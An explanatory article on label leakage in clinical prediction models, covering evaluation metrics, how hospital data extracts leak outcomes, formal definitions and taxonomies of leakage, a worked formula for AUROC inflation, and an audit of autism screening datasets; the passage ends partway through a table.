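# Label leakage in tabular and clinical prediction: when input features contain the outcome

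## Prediction from tables of records, and how accuracy is measured

Label leakage occurs when the table of past cases used to train a prediction model contains information about the outcome that nobody would have when the model makes its prediction. The model then scores well in testing but performs worse in use. This can happen in any field that predicts from stored records. Medicine is especially exposed because hospitals keep long records of every patient and researchers build many models from them. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that very few of these models reach routine practice.

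### Six patients

Suppose a hospital wants to know, 24 hours after a patient arrives, how likely the patient is to die before discharge. The table shows six invented admissions.

| Patient | Age | Highest blood lactate, first 24 hours (mmol/L) | Lowest systolic blood pressure, first 24 hours (mmHg) | Died in hospital | Model's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 4.6 | 84 | 1 | 0.62 |
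| B | 58 | 1.9 | 104 | 1 | 0.21 |
| C | 77 | 3.1 | 92 | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 66 | 1.4 | 118 | 0 | 0.12 |
| E | 45 | 2.2 | 110 | 0 | 0.09 |
| F | 34 | 0.9 | 121 | 0 | 0.03 |

The features, the input columns from which the model predicts, are age, blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The label, often called the target, is the outcome the model learns to predict, here "died in hospital". The prediction time, when the model must make its prediction in real use, is 24 hours after admission. A lactate result from the third day therefore does not belong in the table, even though the hospital's database contains it by the time someone builds the table.

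The last column is the output of a model. A learning algorithm produces the model by adjusting a rule until its outputs fit the known outcomes of earlier patients, whose records are the training rows. In logistic regression, the rule is a weighted sum of the features, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. Random forests and XGBoost combine the outputs of many decision trees. None of these algorithms receives information about what a column means or when it was filled in, so a column that correlates with the label in the training rows gets weight, whatever the reason.

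### Counting pairs

Accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is of little use when the outcome is rare. If 2 in 100 patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 98% accurate but identifies no one at risk.

Medical studies more often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive case (here, a patient who died) gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Of the six patients, A and B died and the other four survived, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one death and one survivor. Patient A, at 0.62, ranks above all four survivors. Patient B, at 0.21, ranks above D, E and F but below C. That makes 4 + 3 = 7 correctly ranked pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

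AUROC = correctly ranked pairs / (deaths × survivors) = 7 / 8 = 0.875

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every risk in the table by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.875 but reduce patient A's estimated risk of death to 0.6%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a model for ovarian tumours in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, so they recommend reporting calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies, alongside the AUROC. They add that no AUROC is high enough on its own to show that a model is useful.

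To act on a risk estimate, a ward needs a threshold above which the model flags a patient as high risk. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of the patients who died that the model flagged. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who died. At a threshold of 0.20 the model flags A, B and C, so its sensitivity is 2/2 and its precision 2/3. At a threshold of 0.30 it no longer flags B, and both figures fall to 1/2. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall.

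Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. It is often approximated by averaging the precision at each death in rank order, here 1/1 at A and 2/3 at B, which gives 0.83. If each survivor is replaced by ten copies with the same score, 2 patients in 42 die. The AUROC is 70/80, or 0.875 as before, but the AUPRC drops to 0.58 because ten copies of C now rank between A and B, which lowers the precision at B to 2/12. Some researchers conclude that the AUROC makes models of rare events look better than they are. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because the two metrics measure different things, and they object to the AUPRC because it leaves out the patients whom the model correctly places at low risk. For work on leakage, the practical point is that two AUPRC values are comparable only where the outcome is about equally common.

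### Held-out patients, later patients, other hospitals

The figure of 0.875 is meaningful only if the algorithm was not trained on these six patients. Collins and colleagues used data on 20,207 patients from a trauma trial to show how misleading a model's score on its own training data can be. They repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, fitted a model to each sample using four real predictors of death and ten columns of noise, and scored each model on the same patients used to fit it. In small samples the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to the whole trial reached 0.815.

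Researchers therefore divide the rows into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold out until they score the model. Many also keep a third portion for choosing settings, and machine-learning papers confusingly call this portion the validation set. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into k parts, such as ten, and hold out each part in turn, so every row serves as test data once. These are all forms of internal validation, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients.

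All of a patient's records have to go in either the training set or the test set. If three of a patient's five admissions are in the training set and two are in the test set, the model can score well by learning that patient's peculiarities. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people, where the sample size for a claim about new people is 30. Keeping each patient's records together prevents this fault, called train-test contamination, which is different from label leakage through features.

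Stricter tests score the model on patients from a different time or place. Temporal validation uses patients from a later period, and external validation more broadly uses data that played no part in development, often from another hospital or country. The developers of a covid-19 deterioration model, whose work Collins and colleagues describe, used an intermediate design. They had 74,944 patients in nine regions of the United Kingdom, and they left out one region at a time, refitted the model on the other eight and scored it on the ninth. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which is good evidence that the model does not depend on practices in any one region.

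Collins and colleagues criticize randomly splitting a dataset into training and test halves, which many authors present as a strength of their study. They argue that the split wastes patient data when the dataset is small and adds almost nothing when it is very large. They also object to calling the two halves independent, since both come from the same dataset. This objection matters most for label leakage, because a random test half shares every quirk in how the table was assembled.

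### Where hospital tables come from

Most clinical tables come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of measurements, orders, treatments, notes and bills. Researchers usually work on an extract, a copy of part of the record that database staff have pulled out and rearranged.

A table for training a model can only be completed after the outcomes are known. If the model predicts, 24 hours after admission, which patients will die in hospital, the builder of the table must wait for the admissions to end. By then each record covers the whole stay, and the builder has to reconstruct which parts of it existed at 24 hours.

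Hospital data systems also add delays. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes how records at the University of Michigan were copied overnight from the EHR into one database, then transferred to a research warehouse, where an entry arrived between a day and a week after staff had made it. Staff may also backdate vital signs, so the warehouse can list a reading at an hour when the live system did not yet have it. To run their model, which predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection, on current patients, the team had to build a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The model's AUROC was 0.778 on the warehouse data for 2019–2020 and 0.767 on 26,864 live hospital stays in the following year. The drop is small and the confidence intervals overlap widely, but Ötles and colleagues traced most of the overall loss of performance to the difference between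 the two data routes and little to changes in patients or care.

ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes of the International Classification of Diseases, are among the most convenient columns in any extract. A table can give each code its own column, with 1 for patients who have the code and 0 for the rest. Hospitals assign the codes largely for billing, and coders finalise them after discharge. Billing also affects the order of the codes. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* documentation page, coders must list sepsis second, after the infection that caused it, so the order is a poor guide to what mattered most in a patient's illness.

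That page documents one table in MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a database used in much of this research. MIMIC contains deidentified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers can use it after completing a training course and signing an agreement. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which covers patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. It includes about 546,000 hospital stays by some 223,000 people, and about 94,000 stays in intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that in version 2.2, an earlier release that stops at 2019, 2.1% of hospital stays and 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended with the patient dying in hospital.

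MIMIC is an example of how an extract leaves out information. Its builders removed the audit trails, which log who changed what and when. For bacterial cultures they kept only the final reading, although the laboratory usually sends doctors interim results first. They also shifted each patient's dates by a separate random amount to protect privacy. Intervals within a patient's record stay the same, but researchers can place different patients in calendar time only to within a three-year range.

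Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, reviewed 1,307 studies on open intensive-care databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, the release before MIMIC-IV, and 878 had death as the main outcome. Among the 594 prediction studies, 436 reported an AUROC, with a median of 0.840. The established severity scores that some studies used as a comparison had a median of 0.733. These figures mix many outcomes and patient groups, so they give only a rough idea of a typical result.

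### A column that holds the answer

UCSB Library's *Data leakage* lesson introduces leakage with its extreme case, a table that includes the outcome itself as a feature. A less obvious case arises if we add a column to the table of six patients for a palliative care ICD code, with 1 for A and B and 0 for the others. A model with this column can rank B above C, which raises the AUROC from 7/8 to 8/8.

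Testing on held-out patients does not expose the problem. The algorithm gives the code a large weight because the code is correlated with death in the training rows. That weight also improves predictions in the test rows, because the same coders filled in the column there by the same procedure and equally late. On the ward at 24 hours, the column is blank for all six patients, so the model has only age, lactate and blood pressure to use. It may well do worse than the model that scored 0.875, because the algorithm chose the weights for those three features to work in combination with the code.

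In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital using only the ICD codes from the same admission. They deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. The data were 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death. The split was careful by the usual standards. They divided the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and removed from the last two sets any patient who also appeared in the training set. On the test admissions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Published models that used far more of the record had performed less well on the same database.

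It is uncertain how much later those test admissions were, because MIMIC shifts its dates, but even a perfect split by calendar year would have made little difference, since coders worked from finished notes in both 2009 and 2019. Testing at another American hospital would probably not have exposed the leak either, because coders there also write up the stay after it ends. Baygin and colleagues warn that a validation score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, and that repeating the split only makes that score steadier. They are concerned with splits that put one person's records in both the training and test sets, but the warning applies equally to a column that staff fill in too late. Every row in the extract, training or test, describes a patient whose stay is over, while the hospital wants predictions for patients who are still admitted.

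## What makes a feature a leak, and how much it can inflate accuracy

The palliative care code is useless to a model that estimates the risk of death 24 hours after admission. But it would be a sensible input for a model that sorts finished admissions for an audit of end-of-life care, because the auditors already have the code when they run the model. A definition of leakage therefore has to refer to the model's purpose as well as its columns.

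### Legitimate information

The usual definition of leakage, from Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012), is the introduction of information about the target that the modeller should not legitimately have. They tie the definition to an explicitly stated modelling goal, partly so that it also covers datasets whose rows are not independent.

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) had already argued that a feature's legitimacy depends on the prediction problem in *Medical Data Mining*, an account of two prediction competitions that their team won. They give the example of a model that predicts sickness from days missed at work. The association is real, but employees miss work because they are ill, so the absences have not yet happened when the prediction is needed. Rosset and colleagues do not require a feature to cause the outcome. Grey hair does not cause heart disease,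 but a model may use it because it is associated with age and doctors can see it at the time of prediction. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* compares a leak to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial, where the people assessing patients find out who received the drug.

The definition can be put in symbols. Let y be one patient's label, and write legit(y) for everything that the model's user may draw on to infer y. The basic conditions are:

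x ∈ legit(y) for every feature x, and y ∉ legit(y)

Every input must be something the user may use for this prediction, and the label never qualifies. The modeller has to decide what belongs in legit(y), the set of allowed inputs, because the table alone does not contain that information.

Nearly every prediction about the future adds a condition on time, which Kaufman and colleagues call the no-time-machine requirement. If a(x) is the moment when x becomes available to the user and t is the prediction time, then:

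legit(y) ⊆ {x : a(x) ≤ t}

A legitimate feature must be available by the prediction time, but a feature available by then can still defeat the model's purpose.

*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' results from the logs of online courses, applies the time condition to individual records. Let R be all the records of one student, τ(r) the time stamp of record r, and φ a fixed procedure that turns records into features. The features for cut-off t must then satisfy:

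x(t) = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t})

The builder of the table discards everything stamped after the cut-off before computing the features. Reversing the order can let later values into the features. Suppose that patient B's lactate peaks at 1.9 in the first 24 hours and rises to 7.3 on the fourth day. A builder who first computes the highest lactate of each stay attaches 7.3 to the admission row, which carries the time of admission. Deleting every row stamped after 24 hours then leaves 7.3 in the table. A builder who filters the lactate results first gets 1.9. For hospital data, τ(r) should be the storage time, when the value entered the database, because a blood sample drawn at hour 23 may have no result until hour 25.

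To put the definition into practice, Kaufman and colleagues propose a learn-predict separation. The people who collect the data tag each value with the predictions for which it is legitimate, and the modeller uses the tags to build both the training rows and the evaluation rows. Besides the condition on features, the separation places a condition on training rows. For every training row (x′, y′) and every evaluation label y:

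x′ ∈ legit(y) and y′ ∈ legit(y)

The modeller may not train on anything that would be illegitimate for predicting the cases used in evaluation. Training on a duplicate of a test patient's row breaks this condition, as does training on a row from 2020 when the test patient dates from 2015 and the aim is to predict the future. The condition on features rules out label leakage, and the condition on training rows rules out train-test contamination.

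### Direct and indirect encoding

A feature encodes the label directly if it is the label, is derived from the label, or is an input to the rule that defined the label. For example, a date-of-death column encodes the label when the outcome is death. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, describes a less obvious case, in which a questionnaire score determines the label and the features include both the score and the individual answers. A model trained on these features can predict the label just by reconstructing the scoring rule.

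Features that encode the outcome indirectly, which many researchers call proxies, are produced by the outcome, by people's response to it, or by the way someone assembled the records. The palliative care code, for example, records a response to a patient who is expected to die. In one of the competitions that Rosset and colleagues won, even the patient number was a proxy. Some features fall near the border between direct and indirect encoding, such as the code for brain death, which Ramadan and colleagues point out is nearly the same as the label "died in hospital".

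Researchers disagree about whether features used to define the label count as leaks. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) distinguishes them from leaking features because a doctor who diagnoses an illness by a consensus definition properly uses the same measurements. In its view, the problem is that the measurements are used both as inputs and to define the output. *Label leakage unmasked* treats the same situation as a clear case of leakage. The answer depends largely on the model's purpose. If a hospital wants software that applies a diagnostic rule automatically, the rule's inputs are legitimate, but if it wants to predict who will meet the rule next year, the measurements that later defined the diagnosis are not. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, similarly argues that models that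 recognise kidney disease from kidney tests may be useful for classification, but that their high accuracy is not evidence of early prediction.

Papers use "target leakage" to mean different things, which can cause mistakes. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding leakage, uses the term for predictors that carry direct information about the outcome's definition, including billing codes and drugs that follow from a diagnosis. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, call this "feature-to-target leakage". They use "target leakage" only for procedures that need a new case's label before they can process the case, such as some methods for making brain scans from different sites comparable.

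### Illegitimate features among eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) contains the most widely used classification, which divides leakage of every kind into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1: training and test data not cleanly separated | L1.1 No test set | Researchers score a model on its own training rows |
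| | L1.2 Joint pre-processing | Researchers copy rare cases to balance the data, then split it, so copies land on both sides |
| | L1.3 Joint feature selection | Researchers choose columns with the help of the test rows |
| | L1.4 Duplicates | The same row sits in both sets |
| L2: illegitimate features | No sub-types | A model predicts hypertension from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| L3: test data do not match the scientific claim | L3.1 Temporal leakage | Test rows are older than training rows |
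| | L3.2 Non-independence | Images of one patient appear in both sets |
| | L3.3 Sampling bias | A test set for autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Label leakage is type L2 in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy. The hypertension example comes from *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021), which criticised a published model that was meant to predict who would develop hypertension within a year. The model had been tested on unseen data from the following year. Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons why the column for antihypertensive drugs is illegitimate. The model would not have this information for a new patient, and if a doctor already knows that the patient takes these drugs, predicting hypertension is trivial. The second reason concerns the model's purpose, so it would apply even if the column met the no-time-machine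 requirement.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide L2 further because judging a feature takes domain knowledge and the answer varies by problem. An analyst can find duplicate rows (L1.4) without knowing any medicine, but cannot tell from the data alone when a hospital fills in a column. Kapoor and Narayanan instead ask researchers to state which features suit the task and why. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning research, also lists feature legitimacy separately from train-test separation. It adds that having many features makes illegitimate ones more likely and each column harder to examine. Tables with one column per diagnosis code have this problem.

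Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. Every review reported some form of leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. That total is a lower bound because fields use different words for the same faults, which prevented a systematic search, and because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. It also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, since the reviews are not a coherent sample of all published work.

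A May 2024 update to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* raises the count of affected papers to 648 in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of these papers. Seven of the 41 reviews list illegitimate features among the faults: two in medicine and one each in radiology, computer security, sustainable energy, law and political science. The fault may be fairly uncommon, but reviewers may also miss it because papers usually describe the data split and seldom describe when each column was filled in.

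The political science entry is Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression. All four papers that made the comparison contained leakage, and one of them used proxies for the target. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Leakage can mislead researchers about both how accurate a method is and which method to use.

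In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) argue that the classification is too broad because it includes sampling bias (L3.3). They consider this a biased evaluation and not a leak, since no information passes from the test data into training. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it inflates the score through a spurious association between features and outcome. The objection does not affect L2. Apicella and colleagues also argue that leakage depends on the task, and they apply this to training rows as well. If a model only has to label a fixed, known set of cases, its developers may use the features of those cases during training.

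### Faults that resemble label leakage

Several other faults also produce a model that does well in testing and badly later, and each needs a different remedy.

Train-test contamination comes from how rows are divided between the training and test sets. Sasse and colleagues demonstrate it with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants include many siblings. They used ten-fold cross-validation to predict three psychological test scores from patterns of brain connectivity. Accuracy was higher overall when siblings could fall on opposite sides of the split than when families were kept together. Keeping families together fixes the evaluation because a scan is a legitimate feature for a new person, but it does not help when staff fill in a column after the outcome. The two faults can occur together. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) examines data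 that follow the same units over time, where leakage can come from predictors measured in the same period as the outcome or from a split that ignores time. The leaky classifiers had significantly higher AUROCs than the clean ones.

Overfitting means that a model has learned chance patterns in its training rows. Sasse and colleagues give the extreme case of an algorithm that labels each patient by looking up the most similar training case. It is always right on the rows it has stored, but that does not show how accurate it will be on new ones. A held-out test set exposes overfitting because those chance patterns do not recur there. Claudia Perlich, a co-author of *Leakage in data mining*, notes in Data Skeptic's interview *Predictive Models on Random Data* that leakage is technically different, since the held-out rows carry the same artificial signal.

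A shortcut is a signal that accompanies the outcome in the training data but has little to do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe pneumonia models trained on images from one hospital that did not work at another, because the two hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Such a signal is present when the doctor needs the prediction, so the model may keep working at the first hospital, whereas a model that relies on a column filled in only later fails even there. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts and leaks are hard to separate, since a model that relies on features missing in use could also count as having learned the wrong thing. They call this leakage because it leads to an overestimate of how well the model generalises.

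Confounding affects the explanation of a prediction more than its accuracy. In an example from Sasse and colleagues, a feature of brain structure changes with age, and the risk of Parkinson's disease also rises with age, so the feature predicts the disease even though it plays no part in it. Doctors can measure the feature before they need the prediction, so using it is legitimate if prediction is their only goal. It causes problems when researchers mistake it for a sign of the disease process or apply the model to people of a different age range. It may also lead the model to miss young patients.

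### How much a leak adds to the AUROC

The inflation can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the leak is a binary column, such as the palliative care code, that equals 1 for a share s of the patients who die (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the survivors (its false-positive rate). The model also has a clean score, built from legitimate features, with AUROC A. Assume that the leak and the clean score are independent given the label, so that among patients who die, for example, the code is equally common at high and low scores. The model ranks everyone with the code above everyone without it, and uses the clean score to order patients within each group.

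An invented example has 10,000 admissions with 200 deaths, s = 0.60, f = 0.02 and A = 0.70. The code marks 120 of the 200 deaths and 196 of the 9,800 survivors. Pairing each death with each survivor gives 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs, which fall into four groups.

| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | No code | 1,152,480 | s(1 − f) = 0.588 | 1 |
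| Code | Code | 23,520 | sf = 0.012 | A |
| No code | No code | 768,320 | (1 − s)(1 − f) = 0.392 | A |
| No code | Code | 15,680 | (1 − s)f = 0.008 | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the AUROC with the leak:

AUROC = s(1 − f) + [sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)]A = 0.588 + 0.404 × 0.70 ≈ 0.87

Subtracting A shows where the improvement comes from:

gain = s(1 − f)(1 − A) − (1 − s)fA ≈ 0.176 − 0.006 ≈ 0.17

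Here 0.176 is the share of pairs that the clean score ranks wrongly and the code corrects, and 0.006 is the share that the clean score ranks correctly and the code reverses. If no survivor has the code, f is 0 and the gain is s(1 − A), so the leak closes a fraction s of the gap between the clean AUROC and a perfect 1.0. The formula does not include the proportion of patients who die, so the inflation does not depend on how common the outcome is.

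With f fixed at 0.02, the AUROC in testing is as follows.

| Share of deaths with the code (s) | Code alone (A = 0.50) | Clean AUROC 0.70 | Clean AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If a leaked code marks only 10% of deaths, ranking patients by the code first very slightly lowers the AUROC of a clean score that starts at 0.85. A properly fitted model would give the code less weight, so the formula gives a lower bound on the AUROC that the best combination of code and score can achieve. For a leak as strong as the one in the example, the bound almost equals that best AUROC.

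Published results span a similar range. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studies models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. One feature was the student's response time, which a tutoring system cannot know until the student answers. Removing it lowered the AUROC only from 0.777 to 0.771 on one dataset and from 0.786 to 0.775 on another. At the other end, Ramadan and colleagues trained models on diagnosis codes alone, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.976. With a clean AUROC of 0.70 and f = 0.02, a single code would have to mark about 94% of deaths to reach 0.976. Their models could combine many codes, so no single code had to mark that many.

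### When the column is blank

Twenty-four hours after admission, no patient on the ward has the code yet, so it can't separate any pair of patients. The clean score alone ranks them, and the AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.70. Assuming independence, this ranking is as good as it would have been without the leak.

The estimated risks are still wrong, although this error does not affect the AUROC. During training, 40% of the patients who died and 98% of the survivors had no code, so the model learned to multiply the odds of death by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, whenever the column was blank. On the ward the column is blank for every patient, so the model lowers everyone's odds by this factor. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets an estimate of about 4.3%. If the ward acts on estimates above 5%, it will act only on patients whose true risk is above about 11%.

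The ranking can also get worse, for two reasons. One is a shortage of data. A decision tree that splits first on the code sends all patients on the ward down the "no code" branch, so whatever it has learned about the effects of age, lactate and blood pressure on them comes from the 80 deaths in that branch's training data instead of all 200.

The more serious reason is that the independence assumption rarely holds, because staff do not assign codes at random. Suppose that in the same 10,000 admissions, 3,140 patients are over 75, of whom 140 die, and 6,860 are younger, of whom 60 die. Age is the only legitimate feature. The palliative care team sees only patients over 75, so all 120 deaths and 196 survivors with the code are in the older group. A model trained on both age and the code can separate older patients with the code, older patients without it, and younger patients.

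| Group in the training data | Patients | Deaths | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75, code | 316 | 120 | 38.0% |
| Over 75, no code | 2,824 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 75 or younger | 6,860 | 60 | 0.9% |

These estimates are correct for the extract. Among patients without a code, the older ones died slightly less often, because most of the older patients who died had a code. Logistic regression reproduces all three risks exactly, which requires a negative weight on age over 75. The AUROC in testing is 0.80, counting each tie as half a correct pair.

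On the ward no patient has the code, so the model ranks younger patients as higher risk than older ones. Its AUROC there is 0.30, worse than chance, whereas a model trained on age alone would score 0.70. Its estimates for younger patients are still correct, but it gives older patients a risk of 0.7% when their true risk is 4.5%. Real models have more features and will seldom fail so badly. But the example shows that a hospital cannot repair such a model by leaving the column empty or deleting it when the model goes live, because the model has already learned the wrong weight for age. Only retraining without the code removes that weight.

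## Features from which the label was computed

The palliative care code was correlated with death, but no formula connected the two. In the plainest kind of direct encoding there is such a formula, because someone computed the label from columns that are still in the table:

y = g(x_R)

Here g is a fixed rule and x_R is the set of features it uses. Such rule-derived labels are common in medicine. The PHQ-9 questionnaire screens for depression by comparing a total score with a cut-off, and the MELD score grades liver disease by applying a formula to laboratory results. *Label leakage unmasked* gives both as examples, along with the sleep and activity labels that wearable devices assign by fixed cut-offs.

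### Learning the rule instead of the disease

The Q-CHAT-10 is a questionnaire in which parents answer ten questions about a toddler's behaviour, such as whether the child points at things or responds to their name. Each answer counts 1 if it suggests autism and 0 if it does not. In a widely used public dataset of 1,054 toddlers, the label comes from the total:

y = 1 if a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀ > 3, otherwise y = 0

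Logistic regression can represent this rule exactly. It only has to give every answer the same weight w and set the constant to −3.5w:

log-odds = w(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀ − 3.5)

With w = 10, a child with a score of 3 has log-odds of −5, or a predicted probability of 0.7%, and a child with a score of 4 has a predicted probability of 99.3%. The training labels contain no exceptions to the cutoff, so larger weights always fit them better.

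Given the ten answers, the label does not depend on anything else about the child, including whether the child is autistic. If someone replaced every parent's answers with coin tosses and recomputed the labels, the model would still separate the held-out rows perfectly, because their labels would come from the same formula.

Unlike a model that relies on a late diagnosis code, a model of this kind has all its inputs when the clinic runs it, because parents have already answered the questions. It therefore continues to match the questionnaire result, but adding up the ten answers would do the same, so it is wrong to claim that the model detects autism.

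Vakadkar, Purkayastha and Krishnan (2021), in *Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children Using Machine Learning Techniques*, made that claim about the toddler dataset. They explained that a score above 3 sets the label, and removed the total score as one of three "non-contributing" columns, but kept the ten answers. They trained five algorithms on 843 children and tested them on the other 211. Logistic regression was right for 97.15% of the test children, naive Bayes for 94.79%, a support vector machine for 93.84%, nearest neighbours for 90.52% and a random forest for 81.52%. (Their counts of right and wrong predictions give 180 of 211, or 85%, for the random forest.) They attributed the success of logistic regression partly to the small sample. A more likely reason is that logistic regression computes a weighted sum and the label is a sum with a cut-off, whereas a decision tree has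 to approximate the sum by splitting on one answer at a time. Adding up the answers would have given the right label for all 211 children.

Vakadkar and colleagues concluded that such models can accurately detect autism in children. They gave the small dataset as their main limitation, and *Early Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder Through Automated Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that criticism. But data from more toddlers would only have helped the algorithms learn the cut-off more precisely.

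Other work on these questionnaires reports similar figures. The survey *Information and Communication Technologies to Support Early Screening of Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives accuracies of 92.8% to 97.9% for models by Fadi Thabtah and his colleagues. Thabtah collected the data through a mobile app that already adds up the score and refers people above the threshold for assessment. Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, cite a pair of models for boys and girls with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97, and a neural network with a sensitivity of 100%.

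The pattern also occurs with the longer instruments that specialists use. Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, found that 7 of the 93 questions in a standard parent interview were enough to classify autism with 99.9% accuracy. The archive that supplied the data had used the answers to the same interview to assign each person's status. It included 891 people with autism and 75 without, so a model that classified everyone as autistic would have been 92% accurate. *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier* applied an eight-item classifier to 2,616 score sheets from a structured observation of children. The labels came from the instrument's scoring algorithm, applied to the same sheets.

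### The audit of the autism datasets

*Label leakage unmasked*, published in June 2026, merged the toddler data with a second public dataset of 6,075 children, adolescents and adults who had answered the AQ-10, another ten-item questionnaire. The audit began by comparing each row's score with its label.

| Dataset | Score | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers (Q-CHAT-10) | Above 3 | 728 | 0 |
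| Toddlers (Q-CHAT-10) | 3 or below | 0 | 326 |
| Older groups (AQ-10) | 6 or above | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older groups (AQ-10) | Below 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

The rule holds for all 1,054 toddlers. In the older groups, nobody with a score below 6 has a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more have a negative label.

Next, the auditors trained the same models on three versions of the merged table, using five-fold cross-validation. Gradient boosting, which builds each decision tree to correct the errors of the previous ones, had the highest AUROC on the last two versions and tied for the highest on the first.

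| Feature set | Columns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Score, ten answers, demographics | 1.000 |
| No score | Ten answers, demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | Age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth, family history of autism | 0.766 |

Deleting the score column, as Vakadkar and colleagues did, removes only a small part of the inflation. Deleting the answers as well removes much more.

The 1.000 in the first row does not fit well with the one-sided rule for the AQ-10. On the full table, the best models classified every held-out row correctly, including the 1,076 people who scored 6 or more but were labelled negative. They could do this only if the columns determine the label exactly. The simplest explanation is that the AQ-10 label uses a cut-off higher than 6. If the cut-off were 7, for example, all 1,076 people would have scored exactly 6, and the table would show the same one-sided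 pattern. The auditors tested only a cut-off of 6.

The 0.946 is also lower than it should be if the score is the sum of the ten answers. The answers would then contain all the information in the score, and logistic regression could represent a sum with one cut-off for toddlers and another for everyone else. Yet no algorithm exceeded 0.95 without the score column, so some recorded scores in the AQ-10 data probably differ from the sum of the recorded answers. If so, the answers would predict the label better in a cleaner dataset than 0.946 suggests.

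The auditors compared 16 models, including neural networks designed for tables and simple methods that average the outcomes of similar people. Using only demographics, the best model of each type scored between 0.727 and 0.766. The auditors conclude that performance is limited by the columns rather than the choice of algorithm. This is convincing for these five columns because the table no longer contains the answers that determine the label.

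### What remains in the demographics

The figure of 0.766 is itself inflated, as the auditors point out. About 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with about 30% of the older groups, so a model can gain accuracy by working out which dataset a row came from. The counts above show how much this is worth. Toddlers make up 728 of the 2,532 positive rows (28.8%) and 326 of the 4,597 negative rows (7.1%). A model that ranks every toddler above everyone else, and has no other information, reaches an AUROC of

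(1 + 0.288 − 0.071) / 2 ≈ 0.61

The auditors measured the effect by removing the age columns and by analysing the two datasets separately.

| Demographics-only model | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Merged data, all five columns | 0.766 | |
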